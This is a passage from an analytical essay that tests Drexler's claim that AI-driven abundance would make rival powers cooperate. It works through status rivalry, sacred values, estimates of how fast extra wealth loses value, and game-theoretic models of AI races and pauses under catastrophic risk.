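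The statistical evidence has a similar weakness, because researchers often estimate a state's status from how many countries send diplomats to it, and a loss of trust could both reduce that number and make war more likely. Renshon therefore ran an experiment, described in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015). His subjects were political and military leaders attending a Harvard programme and a matched group from the Boston area. He made some of them fear a loss of status, then had them play a game about war and peace in which they could keep putting real money into a losing cause.

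On average, threatened subjects wasted more money, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those with little power wasted considerably more, while powerful ones showed no significant decline in judgment. The result for powerful subjects is mildly reassuring about heads of government. However, the experiment tested whether people would abandon a failing investment, and a threat to status in a laboratory is much milder than publicly losing a technological race.

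Wohlforth (2009) argues in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* that an even distribution of capabilities makes it unclear which power ranks highest, which leads to more dissatisfaction and more clashes, while a very uneven distribution makes the ranking clear. This is a more awkward problem for Drexler because, if Wohlforth is right, moving towards equality makes war more likely even among great powers "with little material cause to fight".

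An equal split of 1,000 units would then be the fairest and perhaps the least frightening division, but it would also leave the most doubt about which power ranked first. A 90/10 split would make the ranking obvious but give B much more reason to fear A. Drexler's argument would hold only if both powers were secure and rich enough to tolerate an undecided contest for first place.

Lin (2021), in *Challenges from Below*, argues that rising powers care whether smaller states defer to them, so provocation from a small state can leave a rising power dissatisfied. Abundance might make this worse, because a small country that no longer needed a powerful neighbour's trade or aid would have less reason to defer.

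Status rivalry doesn't have to lead to war. In Levy and Barnhart's roundtable, Barry O'Neill discusses the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. He thinks their appeal was probably prestige, since neither side could defend itself against the other's existing missiles and so the new weapons changed nothing. A much richer world could afford many such displays, which would be wasteful but less dangerous than fighting for status.

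### Values that people refuse to trade

A sacred value is one that its holders refuse to trade for money or other material gain. Drexler's model does not account for such refusals, because it assumes that enough resources can compensate a party for giving something up. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

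All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study, but not all of them treated the issues as sacred. The researchers counted people as moral absolutists if they rejected a trade no matter how much it would benefit their people. By this test, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

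Each participant then responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first asked only for a painful compromise, such as Israeli withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. The second added a material benefit. Settlers might read that the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years, and students that Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side, such as Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return or Israel giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

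The material benefit made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal.

Symbolic concessions, by contrast, made absolutists less hostile. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half among Palestinian students, and intense support for a violent response fell by about three-quarters among settlers. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so the effect seems to have come from the acknowledgement itself.

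The payments were tiny compared with a thousandfold rise in resources, and a large enough offer might change people's minds. After earlier laboratory studies, mostly of American students, some researchers called such values "pseudosacred" because people gave way when the stakes were high enough. But the study by Ginges and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a bigger offer always helps. If people see abundance as a bribe to give up holy land, it could harden their opposition.

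Drexler doesn't have to present it that way. Two rivals could agree to share the gains from AI without trading away their sacred claims, though their dispute over land would remain. This becomes difficult when the same territory has both economic and sacred value. Taiwan matters for its chip factories, but a Chinese leader who regarded it as sacred national soil might refuse any economic deal that appeared to give it up.

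People's survey answers may also differ from what a government would do. In June 2006 the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. That fits the survey results well. But *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, telling interviewers in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel, so an apology would presumably not have moved him.

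Practical benefits can still matter to a wider public. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement and unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone. A government might therefore win majority support for a deal and still face violence from a minority of absolutists.

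### Holy places and indivisible stakes

In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), the political scientist Ron Hassner explains why holy places are so hard to divide. Believers see the site as a whole that would lose its value if divided. They know where its boundaries are, and they accept no substitute, so even a splendid new temple elsewhere wouldn't satisfy people who believe God chose this particular hill.

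A lottery would avoid splitting the site, but a believer who won't give it up for any benefit has little reason to risk losing it in a draw. Sharing works in some places, such as Hebron, where Jews and Muslims use separate parts of the Tomb of the Patriarchs and each group has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. But soldiers guard the arrangement, which followed a massacre of Muslim worshippers there in 1994.

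The dispute over a holy site at Ayodhya in India shows the limits of both division and compensation. In 2010 a court ordered the land split three ways, and all the parties appealed. In 2019 India's Supreme Court gave the whole site to the Hindu side and ordered the government to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque. The state could enforce that ruling on the losers, but rival great powers have no court whose rulings can be enforced on them.

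Hassner thinks religious leaders can sometimes resolve disputes over sacred sites that negotiators can't, because they have the authority to reinterpret a site's meaning. After Israel captured the Temple Mount in 1967, its chief rabbis told Jews not to enter because they might step on the holiest ground while ritually impure. This made it much easier to leave the mosques there under Muslim administration. The solution cost almost nothing, and a thousandfold rise in wealth would not have made it easier to find.

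### Power over other people

In his review of Renshon's book, O'Neill distinguishes power to do something from power over someone. Abundance would let almost everyone do more, but it can't increase everyone's power over everyone else, because one person's authority requires another's obedience.

Drexler concedes that this desire for power over others remains a problem. In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, he adds that his payoffs, which are based on material welfare, may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary. Under those payoffs, a bid for domination is worthwhile only if a power is more than 97.5% confident of winning.

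Suppose a leader would enjoy domination itself enough to raise the value of victory from 100 to 150. The confidence in winning needed to make an attack worthwhile would then fall to 78%. If that enjoyment doubled the value of victory to 200, the threshold would fall to 65%. More wealth for both sides wouldn't remove this temptation, but strong defences could, because even a leader who loves conquest has reason to hold back if an attack would probably fail.

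However, defences between countries do not protect people from those who hold power within their own country. Rulers and employers have usually needed other people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave those people some bargaining power. If AI systems could do all this work, whoever controlled them might no longer need anyone else. Ordinary people would then depend on the goodwill of the powerful, much like Hume's imaginary creatures who are too weak to resist.

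The optimistic answer is that generosity would take very little sacrifice. The guaranteed income that Bostrom and colleagues describe would take less than 0.4% of output once output had risen a thousandfold. Someone who owned everything would lose only 0.004 on the logarithmic scale by giving that up, so even a faint wish to be kind should be enough to make them do it.

But abundance would make it easier to dominate people as well as to be kind to them. A ruler who starves or terrorises the population now loses workers and tax revenue, but a ruler served by machines would lose neither. Someone who enjoyed other people's submission could refuse them even a tiny share of the wealth, or make it conditional on obedience, to keep them dependent.

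Rich societies already support people whose work they don't need, such as prisoners and those too ill to hold a job. That is some evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. But most voters in those societies still have economic and political power, and many expect to need help themselves one day. Their example is weak evidence of how a small group would act if it neither needed nor feared anyone else. Psychological research that Renshon reviews gives some cause for concern, since it links power with overconfidence, ignoring advice and treating other people as objects.

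## How quickly does extra wealth lose its value?

Even a leader who cared only about wealth, and not about rank, holy places or power over others, might gamble for a larger share of it. Whether the gamble makes sense depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, but his result is very sensitive to small changes in that assumption.

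### One number for the curve

Economists often use a family of curves called constant relative risk aversion. The value of having *x* units is

*u*(*x*) = (*x*^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where gamma (γ) sets how fast the value of an additional unit falls. At a gamma of 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm takes its place. If someone becomes ten times richer, an additional unit is worth as much to them as before when gamma is 0, a tenth as much when it is 1, and a hundredth as much when it is 2.

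Suppose again that A can have 500 of 1,000 units for certain, or try for 900 and fall back to 0.5 if the attempt fails. Trying is better only if the chance of failure, *p*, satisfies

*p* < [*u*(900) − *u*(500)] / [*u*(900) − *u*(0.5)].

The top of the fraction is the extra value of the larger share, and the bottom is the difference in value between success and failure. With a gamma of 0, value equals resources, so the fraction is 400 / 899.5, or 44%. With a gamma of 1, it is 8%, as in Drexler's model. With a gamma of 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/*x*. Then 900 units are worth 0.99889, 500 are worth 0.99800 and 0.5 is worth −1, so the fraction is 0.00089 / 1.99889, or about 0.04%.

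| Gamma | Tolerable failure risk, 1.5 units | 1,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 59% | 8% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 47% | 0.04% | 0.00004% |

With 1.5 units to divide, gamma makes only a modest difference. With 1,000 units, A might gamble at nearly even odds or refuse a risk of 1 in 2,000, depending on gamma. If gamma is below 1, the risk A will tolerate eventually stops falling as the total grows, so further abundance doesn't help. The value of wealth has an upper limit if gamma is above 1. At a gamma of 2, that limit is 1, and 500 units already provide 0.998.

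A failure that leaves A worse off than it started increases the denominator of the fraction. If A ends up with 0.05 units, the tolerable risk at 1,000 units changes little for gammas of 0 and 1, but it falls from 0.04% to 0.004% for a gamma of 2. With a gamma of 2, A mostly fears ruin, because dropping from 0.5 to 0.05 units loses it nine times as much value as missing the entire thousandfold rise. Such an A would be cautious even with only 1.5 units to divide, when it would tolerate just a 3% chance of that failure. Leaders have often gone to war at worse odds, so they probably either didn't expect to lose that much or didn't value things this way.

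As in the logarithmic case, the tolerable risk is very small only if a failed attempt destroys the abundance. If a defeated A still gets 100 of the 1,000 units, the tolerable risk is 10% even for a gamma of 2.

### Estimates for individuals

*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimated gamma from six surveys that asked people about their income and how happy or satisfied they were, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. After adjusting for factors such as age, education and employment, it found that a gamma of 1.26 best fitted the answers overall, with estimates from the separate surveys ranging from 1.19 to 1.34. This method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale represents the same increase in happiness as a step from 8 to 9. The paper found some evidence that steps near the top of the scale represent larger increases, but correcting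 for this only lowered the estimate to 1.24.

Other researchers infer gamma from behaviour. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) uses British income taxes, insurance purchases, demand for goods, and how households spread their spending over time. The tax method assumes that governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of value. For example, if someone pays 30% of their income in tax and 40% on the last pound they earn, the implied gamma is about 1.4. Governments also set taxes to win votes and encourage work, so the tax method is only a rough guide. The paper's central estimate was 1.5, and its confidence interval excluded 1, the value that the British Treasury used.

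*The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) combines 1,711 American and British estimates of this elasticity from 158 studies. The average is 1.61 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.05), though studies published since 2000 average only 1.1. The individual estimates vary much more. Nearly all come from data on how people spread their spending over time. Of those, 14% are negative and 26% are above 5.

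Taken at face value, these averages favour Drexler, because a gamma above 1 makes A more cautious than his logarithmic curve does. The tolerable risk is about 3% at a gamma of 1.26 and 0.5% at 1.61. However, Acland and Greenberg's interval, which they consider tight, corresponds to tolerable risks from about 4% down to 0.03%.

These may also be the wrong estimates to use. Happiness surveys measure how happy people are with the income they already have, while A has to choose under risk. Layard and colleagues note that estimates from risky choices range from 0 to 10 or more. One study found that game show contestants hardly minded risk, and another that insurance customers minded it very much. A government deciding whether to race could resemble either group.

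### Beyond the range of the data

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit, and he and Kahneman worked together to find out why. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed answers from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones had prompted them several times a day to rate how they felt. Average happiness rose in line with the logarithm of income to well beyond $200,000, which corresponds to a gamma of about 1. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, but rose faster above that income among the happiest.

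Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found little evidence of levelling off, and there was little data above $200,000.

Killingsworth and colleagues also stress that the relationship is weak. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was only about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites American and German surveys that found no link between income and daily happiness. The size of the effect cancels out of the calculation of tolerable risk, but it matters when wealth competes with other motives. If a seventeenfold rise in income is worth about five points, a leader might easily give it up for revenge or glory.

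Comparisons between countries cover a wider range. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) used data on 155 countries, where output per person ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $64,000. Life satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income and, if anything, more steeply among rich countries, which would suggest a gamma below 1 among those countries. A thousandfold rise would take the richest of these countries to about $64 million per person.

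Killingsworth compared ordinary Americans with millionaires and members of the Forbes list of the 400 wealthiest Americans. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), people worth millions or billions rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. The average was about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 and just above 4 for those earning around $15,000. A logarithmic curve through the two lower figures reaches the ratings of the rich at incomes of several million dollars a year, so the logarithmic pattern may hold even at quite high incomes. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* cautions that the study doesn't prove that money causes happiness. Evidence on the very rich is also scarce. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues could find only one earlier sample of millionaires, which included 49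 people from the 1983 Forbes list.

Even perfect data on today's rich would be a poor guide to a world in which everyone is rich. Part of what wealthy people enjoy may be their rank, which wouldn't improve if everyone got richer. They can also buy only what exists today. If AI made it possible to buy centuries of healthy life, the next hundred million dollars could be worth far more to them than it is now, and gamma at high incomes would be lower than the surveys suggest. Finally, someone who already rates their life at 6 out of 7 has little room to report a large improvement.

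### Leaders and states

The people who decide whether to race will probably live comfortably whatever happens, so their gamma for income may hardly matter. A president may care more about staying in office. Suppose she expects a 90% chance of keeping her job if she seizes the larger share for her country, an 85% chance if she accepts an equal share, and no chance if she tries to seize more and fails. Trying improves her chance of staying in office only if the risk of failure is below about 6% (0.05 / 0.90). But if accepting an equal share would look like surrender and cut her chance to 40%, trying would improve it even at a 55% risk of failure.

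This calculation doesn't include the country's total resources. Abundance restrains her only if voters or party colleagues would reward her for delivering it. They probably would if it made them a thousand times richer, but she may have to face them before the wealth arrives.

A state that wants wealth mainly as a source of power may be even harder to restrain. If A cares only about its share of the world's resources, a failed attempt that returns both sides to 0.5 units leaves it no worse off, because it still holds half. A would try however small its chance of success. If failure left it with a tenth of the total, it would tolerate a 50% risk of failure, however large the total was. Few states are likely to care only about their share, but the estimates for households don't measure how close any state comes to this.

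### Aims that grow with resources

Some people have aims with a gamma of 0, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. For example, someone might believe that a universe with twice as many happy lives is twice as good, and want to settle as many galaxies as possible.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that abundance would make such linear aims more important. As people get richer, they satisfy the desires with quickly diminishing returns and spend more on those whose returns diminish slowly. If they become rich enough, they can spend nearly all their money on a linear preference, even a weak one.

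This can reverse Drexler's result. Suppose A values its own consumption logarithmically but also has an aim on which every unit spent is worth 0.01. With 0.5 units, A ignores the aim, because another unit of consumption is worth 200 times as much. Once A consumes 100 units, the two are worth the same, and A spends everything beyond that on the aim. When trying for 90% of the total, A would accept a 20% risk of failure if the total is 10 units and 11% if it is 100, just as in Drexler's model. The acceptable risk then rises to 30% with 1,000 units and 42% with 10,000. Growth first makes A more cautious, then bolder because of an aim that its present behaviour wouldn't reveal.

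These aims need not be generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies like ornaments. They note that the world's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes might earn in a year ($50 billion out of $800 billion). This is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people much more altruistic. But it doesn't show that extra wealth has lost its value to billionaires, since they may be keeping the rest for other aims for which more wealth remains valuable.

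People with linear moral aims may also set a much higher standard for a good outcome. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that the gap between today's world and an ordinary idea of utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best achievable future. Someone who thinks this way could consider Drexler's Paretotopia wonderful and still believe it misses most of the achievable value.

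Linear aims don't make conflict inevitable. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that parties with different values can do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. With a gamma of 0, A tries for 90% of 1,000 units only if it is more than 56% confident of success, so two evenly matched powers that judged their chances correctly would both prefer to share. But slight overconfidence would be enough to make A try for the 90%, whereas under logarithmic utility A would have to be more than 92% confident.

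Trade works best when only one side has linear aims. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people want an ordinary utopia and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Similarly, B might accept much less than half of the 1,000 units if it got its share first or got the resources closest to home, so A could get most of the total without fighting.

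If both sides have linear aims, they usually have less to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the two sides might still find a use of resources that serves both. For example, if one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, a society whose members are both blissful and wise might serve both groups. But two groups that worship different gods may find no such overlap, even though their values look similar.

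Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a more hopeful view of linear aims. Suppose a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one. If they all fund the shared project, each gets a million times as much of it as they could pay for alone, and ends up a thousand times better off than if everyone had funded their own private project. This depends on having many participants. Two equal powers that pooled their resources would only double the shared project, so both would gain only if each valued it more than half as much as its own. Pooling may therefore be more useful to a large population than to the United States and China.

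Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. Wealth would let her make such threats on a larger scale, and Bob could lose most of what he has even if she never carried one out.

They add that the timing of a bargain could change its outcome. People who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods that quickly become less valuable to them as they get more, whereas people who are already very rich might want only more of the goods that never do. This gives rivals another reason to agree on how to divide the wealth before abundance arrives, while a modest share still looks like a great improvement to both.

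## Do larger gains turn an AI race into a cooperative game?

How quickly extra wealth loses its value to A determines how much risk A should accept for a larger share. Whether A and B race also depends on what each expects the other to do. The payoffs mentioned earlier from Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* come from a table in which each of two powers either cooperates by seeking defensive stability or seeks domination. The table has no option of arming only to deter attack. Drexler thinks that when nobody can predict the effects of AI, deterrence looks the same in practice as a bid for superiority.

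| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks are Drexler's own and reflect his argument in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that neither power could be confident of winning.

### What the table implies

If each power has an even chance of winning when both seek domination, the last cell averages zero and the table, read literally, is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by seeking domination whether B cooperates (100 against 95) or not (0 against −100). As discussed under defensive stability, it becomes an assurance game if a bid for domination against a cooperative rival fails more than 2.5% of the time and failure leaves the bidder with −100.

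Each power still has to trust the other. Suppose a bid for domination fails 20% of the time, so it is worth 60 against a cooperative rival (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), and suppose a power that cooperates while its rival attacks loses 100 whether or not the attack succeeds. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 95*p* − 100(1 − *p*) to A and seeking domination is worth 60*p*. Cooperating is better only if 135*p* is more than 100, so A must be at least 74% sure that B will cooperate. If the defender won whenever an attack failed, 63% would be enough. Two governments that each gave the other a 60% chance of cooperating would race in either case, despite the 20% risk of failure.

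Drexler blames the lack of cooperation on the beliefs of leaders. He thinks they assume that defensive stability is technically impossible, and since neither side will agree to be the loser, a mutual bid for domination looks like the only realistic option. He proposes that whichever power first sees an alternative to this should press its rival towards it. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe, while a warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of national destruction in an arms race.

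Warnings could work well in an assurance game, where B may only need to learn that cooperation is possible and that A wants it. In the prisoner's dilemma, B could believe the warnings and still do better by seeking domination.

### Why bigger payoffs may change nothing

If abundance multiplied every payoff in the table by a thousand, A would choose between 95,000 and 100,000 instead of between 95 and 100, and would still prefer the larger payoff. The thresholds of 2.5% and 74% would also stay the same, because the factor of a thousand cancels out. Abundance can make the powers more cooperative only by changing some payoffs more than others. It might do so because each addition to wealth is worth less than the last, because the losing side also does well, or because a disaster would destroy much more.

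Drexler relies mainly on the falling value of extra wealth. His logarithmic scale measures value relative to the half unit A starts with. When the total is 1.5 units, an equal share is worth only 41% as much to A as a nine-tenths share. When the total is 1,000 units, it is worth 92% as much, and reaching Drexler's 95% would take about 70,000 units. If defeat is always as bad as victory is good, the failure rate needed to turn the table into an assurance game falls from 30% at 1.5 units to 4% at 1,000, a large improvement that comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

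A better outcome for the loser has mixed effects in this table. Suppose the losing power gets 50 instead of −100, so the last cell averages 75. A loses less if it cooperates and its rival betrays it, but it also loses less if its own bid for domination fails. A now prefers to cooperate with a cooperative rival only if the bid would fail more than 10% of the time. If it would fail 20% of the time, A must be 83% confident that its rival will cooperate, up from 74%. In this example, treating the loser well makes A more willing to race. It would do more to encourage restraint if racing also carried a danger that better treatment didn't reduce, such as an AI disaster that harmed both winner and loser.

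The standard economic model of a contest gives a further reason to doubt that a large prize calms rivals. Two rivals spend effort to win a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If A spends *x* and B spends *y*, A's average gain is

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

When both rivals choose their best level of effort, each puts in effort worth a quarter of the prize, *V*, so together they use up half its value. Each puts in 0.25 units for a prize of 1 unit, and 250 for a prize of 1,000.

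Effort in this model depends on the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. If the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%, each spends a fifth of the total instead of a quarter, and if they share equally whoever wins, neither spends anything. Under the logarithmic utility Drexler uses, a 90/10 split leaves a gap of ln(9), or 2.2, whether the total is 1.5 units or 1,000, so abundance doesn't change how hard rivals compete. But abundance makes them compete harder if the winner takes all the growth and the loser keeps only its original half unit. The gap then rises from 0.69 at 1.5 units to 7.6 at 1,000, and each rival is willing to sacrifice eleven times as much utility to win.

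Some of the effort in an AI race brings useful technology sooner, so it isn't all wasted. But one way to compete harder is to skip safety work.

### What happens to the side that loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model on which most later ones are based. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At maximum enmity, a team considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

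In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' relative positions also raises the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead. Drexler, by contrast, wants rivals to reveal more about their weapons, although he would let them keep the secrets that make both sides cautious.

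The prize in this model has a fixed size, so abundance can affect the race only by changing the enmity between teams. A team that expected to live well after a rival's victory would have less reason to cut corners.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it invites attack from rivals. They add that losing control of it would be catastrophic, and that whoever did control it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there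 is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

But another of their examples requires far more trust. In it, American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they should build. They would hold back only if they were at least 90% sure that China would too. Both examples fit the definition of a trust dilemma, so we can infer little from the label alone about how likely cooperation is.

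Katzke and Futerman also argue that states need less confidence in each other as the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if the payoff from racing alone doesn't rise too, but abundance may raise the payoffs from both mutual restraint and racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint becomes worth 1,000 and racing alone 995, with the other payoffs unchanged. The gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is now over a hundred times as wide, yet the required confidence rises from 11% to 17%. The required confidence depends on how much a state loses by racing against a rival that holds back, compared with how much it loses by holding back against a rival that races.

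### Two numbers that decide whether a pause holds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest way to test Drexler's idea, because its model quantifies how badly the loser fares. In the model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A pause only delays development, and one of them still wins. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control, which pausing eliminates. The researchers base the 15% figure on surveys of AI experts.

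A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if *W* is 1 and as much as the winner if *W* is 0. A disaster is worth −*C* to each state, so a *C* of 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched and *W* is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. In the version of the model with little technological uncertainty, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 only if *C* is above about 1.6. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for other values of *W*:

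| Winner's advantage (*W*) | *C* above which a mutual pause is stable | *C* above which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Both thresholds fall as the loser's outcome improves, and if *W* is only 0.1, a state should pause even if it would lose only the prize in a disaster. This supports Drexler's argument. Unlike in his own table, generosity to the loser works here because it doesn't change the risk of disaster.

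But abundance also changes *C*, because Roussel and colleagues measure it relative to the value of winning. If winning becomes more valuable and the disaster stays equally bad, *C* falls. Combining their formula with Drexler's logarithmic scale shows which effect is stronger. Suppose each state starts with half a unit and a disaster would leave it with a hundredth of that.

| Total after growth | What the loser has | *W* | *C* | *C* needed for a stable pause | Is a mutual pause stable? |
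|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.6 | 1.6 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | no |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0 | yes |

If the loser gets none of the growth, abundance turns a stable pause into a race at just under 10 units. If the loser gets a tenth of the total, the pause remains stable. The result depends on the size of the disaster, and a state that expected extinction might refuse to race for any prize. For disasters that people could survive, though, the calculation suggests that abundance makes sharing more important, and promising great wealth without assuring the loser a share could be worse than promising nothing.

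In the model, a gap in ability can also prevent a mutual pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, and *W* is 1. If *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Technological uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. Doubling it in the evenly matched case halves the *C* needed for a pause, from 1.6 to 0.8, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less. This supports Drexler's view that uncertainty should discourage bids for dominance.

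Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but it is a poor measure of what leaders would give up to avoid disaster, because a government can fund a safety institute and keep racing.

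### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan models the last stage of a race, when two rivals are each able to deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. The technology is worth *V* if it is safe, which it is with probability *π*. A disaster costs each rival *D*, the first to deploy pays a cost *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

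leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, because a rival that waits suffers just as much if the leader's system goes wrong. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels out, and leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

For example, let *π* be 80%, *D* 1,000 and *I* 10, and suppose the follower gets nothing. Each rival wants to go first if *V* exceeds 12.5, but deploying brings a gain on average only if *V* exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where both rivals rush to deploy a technology that each expects to leave it worse off. A larger disaster widens this region without deterring either rival.

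A *V* of 1,000 is beyond the suicide region, because deployment then brings a gain on average, even after counting the risk of disaster. But the rivals still rush to deploy at an 80% chance of safety, though more research could have raised it, because neither wants to come second. Greater abundance therefore makes the gamble look worthwhile but doesn't lead the rivals to wait for more safety research.

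Sharing the prize does slow the race in Tan's model. The share that closes the suicide region is

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

which is always below one half. In the example it is 49%. If a disaster cost only 10 instead of 1,000, it would be 14%. A 90/10 split is enough only when the expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is at most an eighth of the cost of deploying. This is a problem for Drexler, whose Paretotopia includes very unequal splits. If Tan is right, such splits might leave everyone rich and still fail to stop the rush, at least where the possible disaster is large. Tan's rivals value resources linearly, though, and under Drexler's curve the follower's tenth would count for much more.

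Tan also considers requiring a deposit that whoever deploys an unsafe system would forfeit. To eliminate the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each rival, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy at the same level of risk. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the disaster would count in full in the state's decision. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the states choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

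Suppose A thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability *r*, and otherwise nothing will happen. The two cases are the extremes, *r* = 0 and *r* = 1. With the numbers above, A deploys if *V* exceeds (10 + 200(1 − *r*)) / 0.8.

| Chance that the rival deploys if A waits | *V* above which A deploys |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back triples the prize needed to set off the rush. Tan's result is therefore more fragile than it first appears, though a real race could come close to it if each side were nearly certain the other would deploy.

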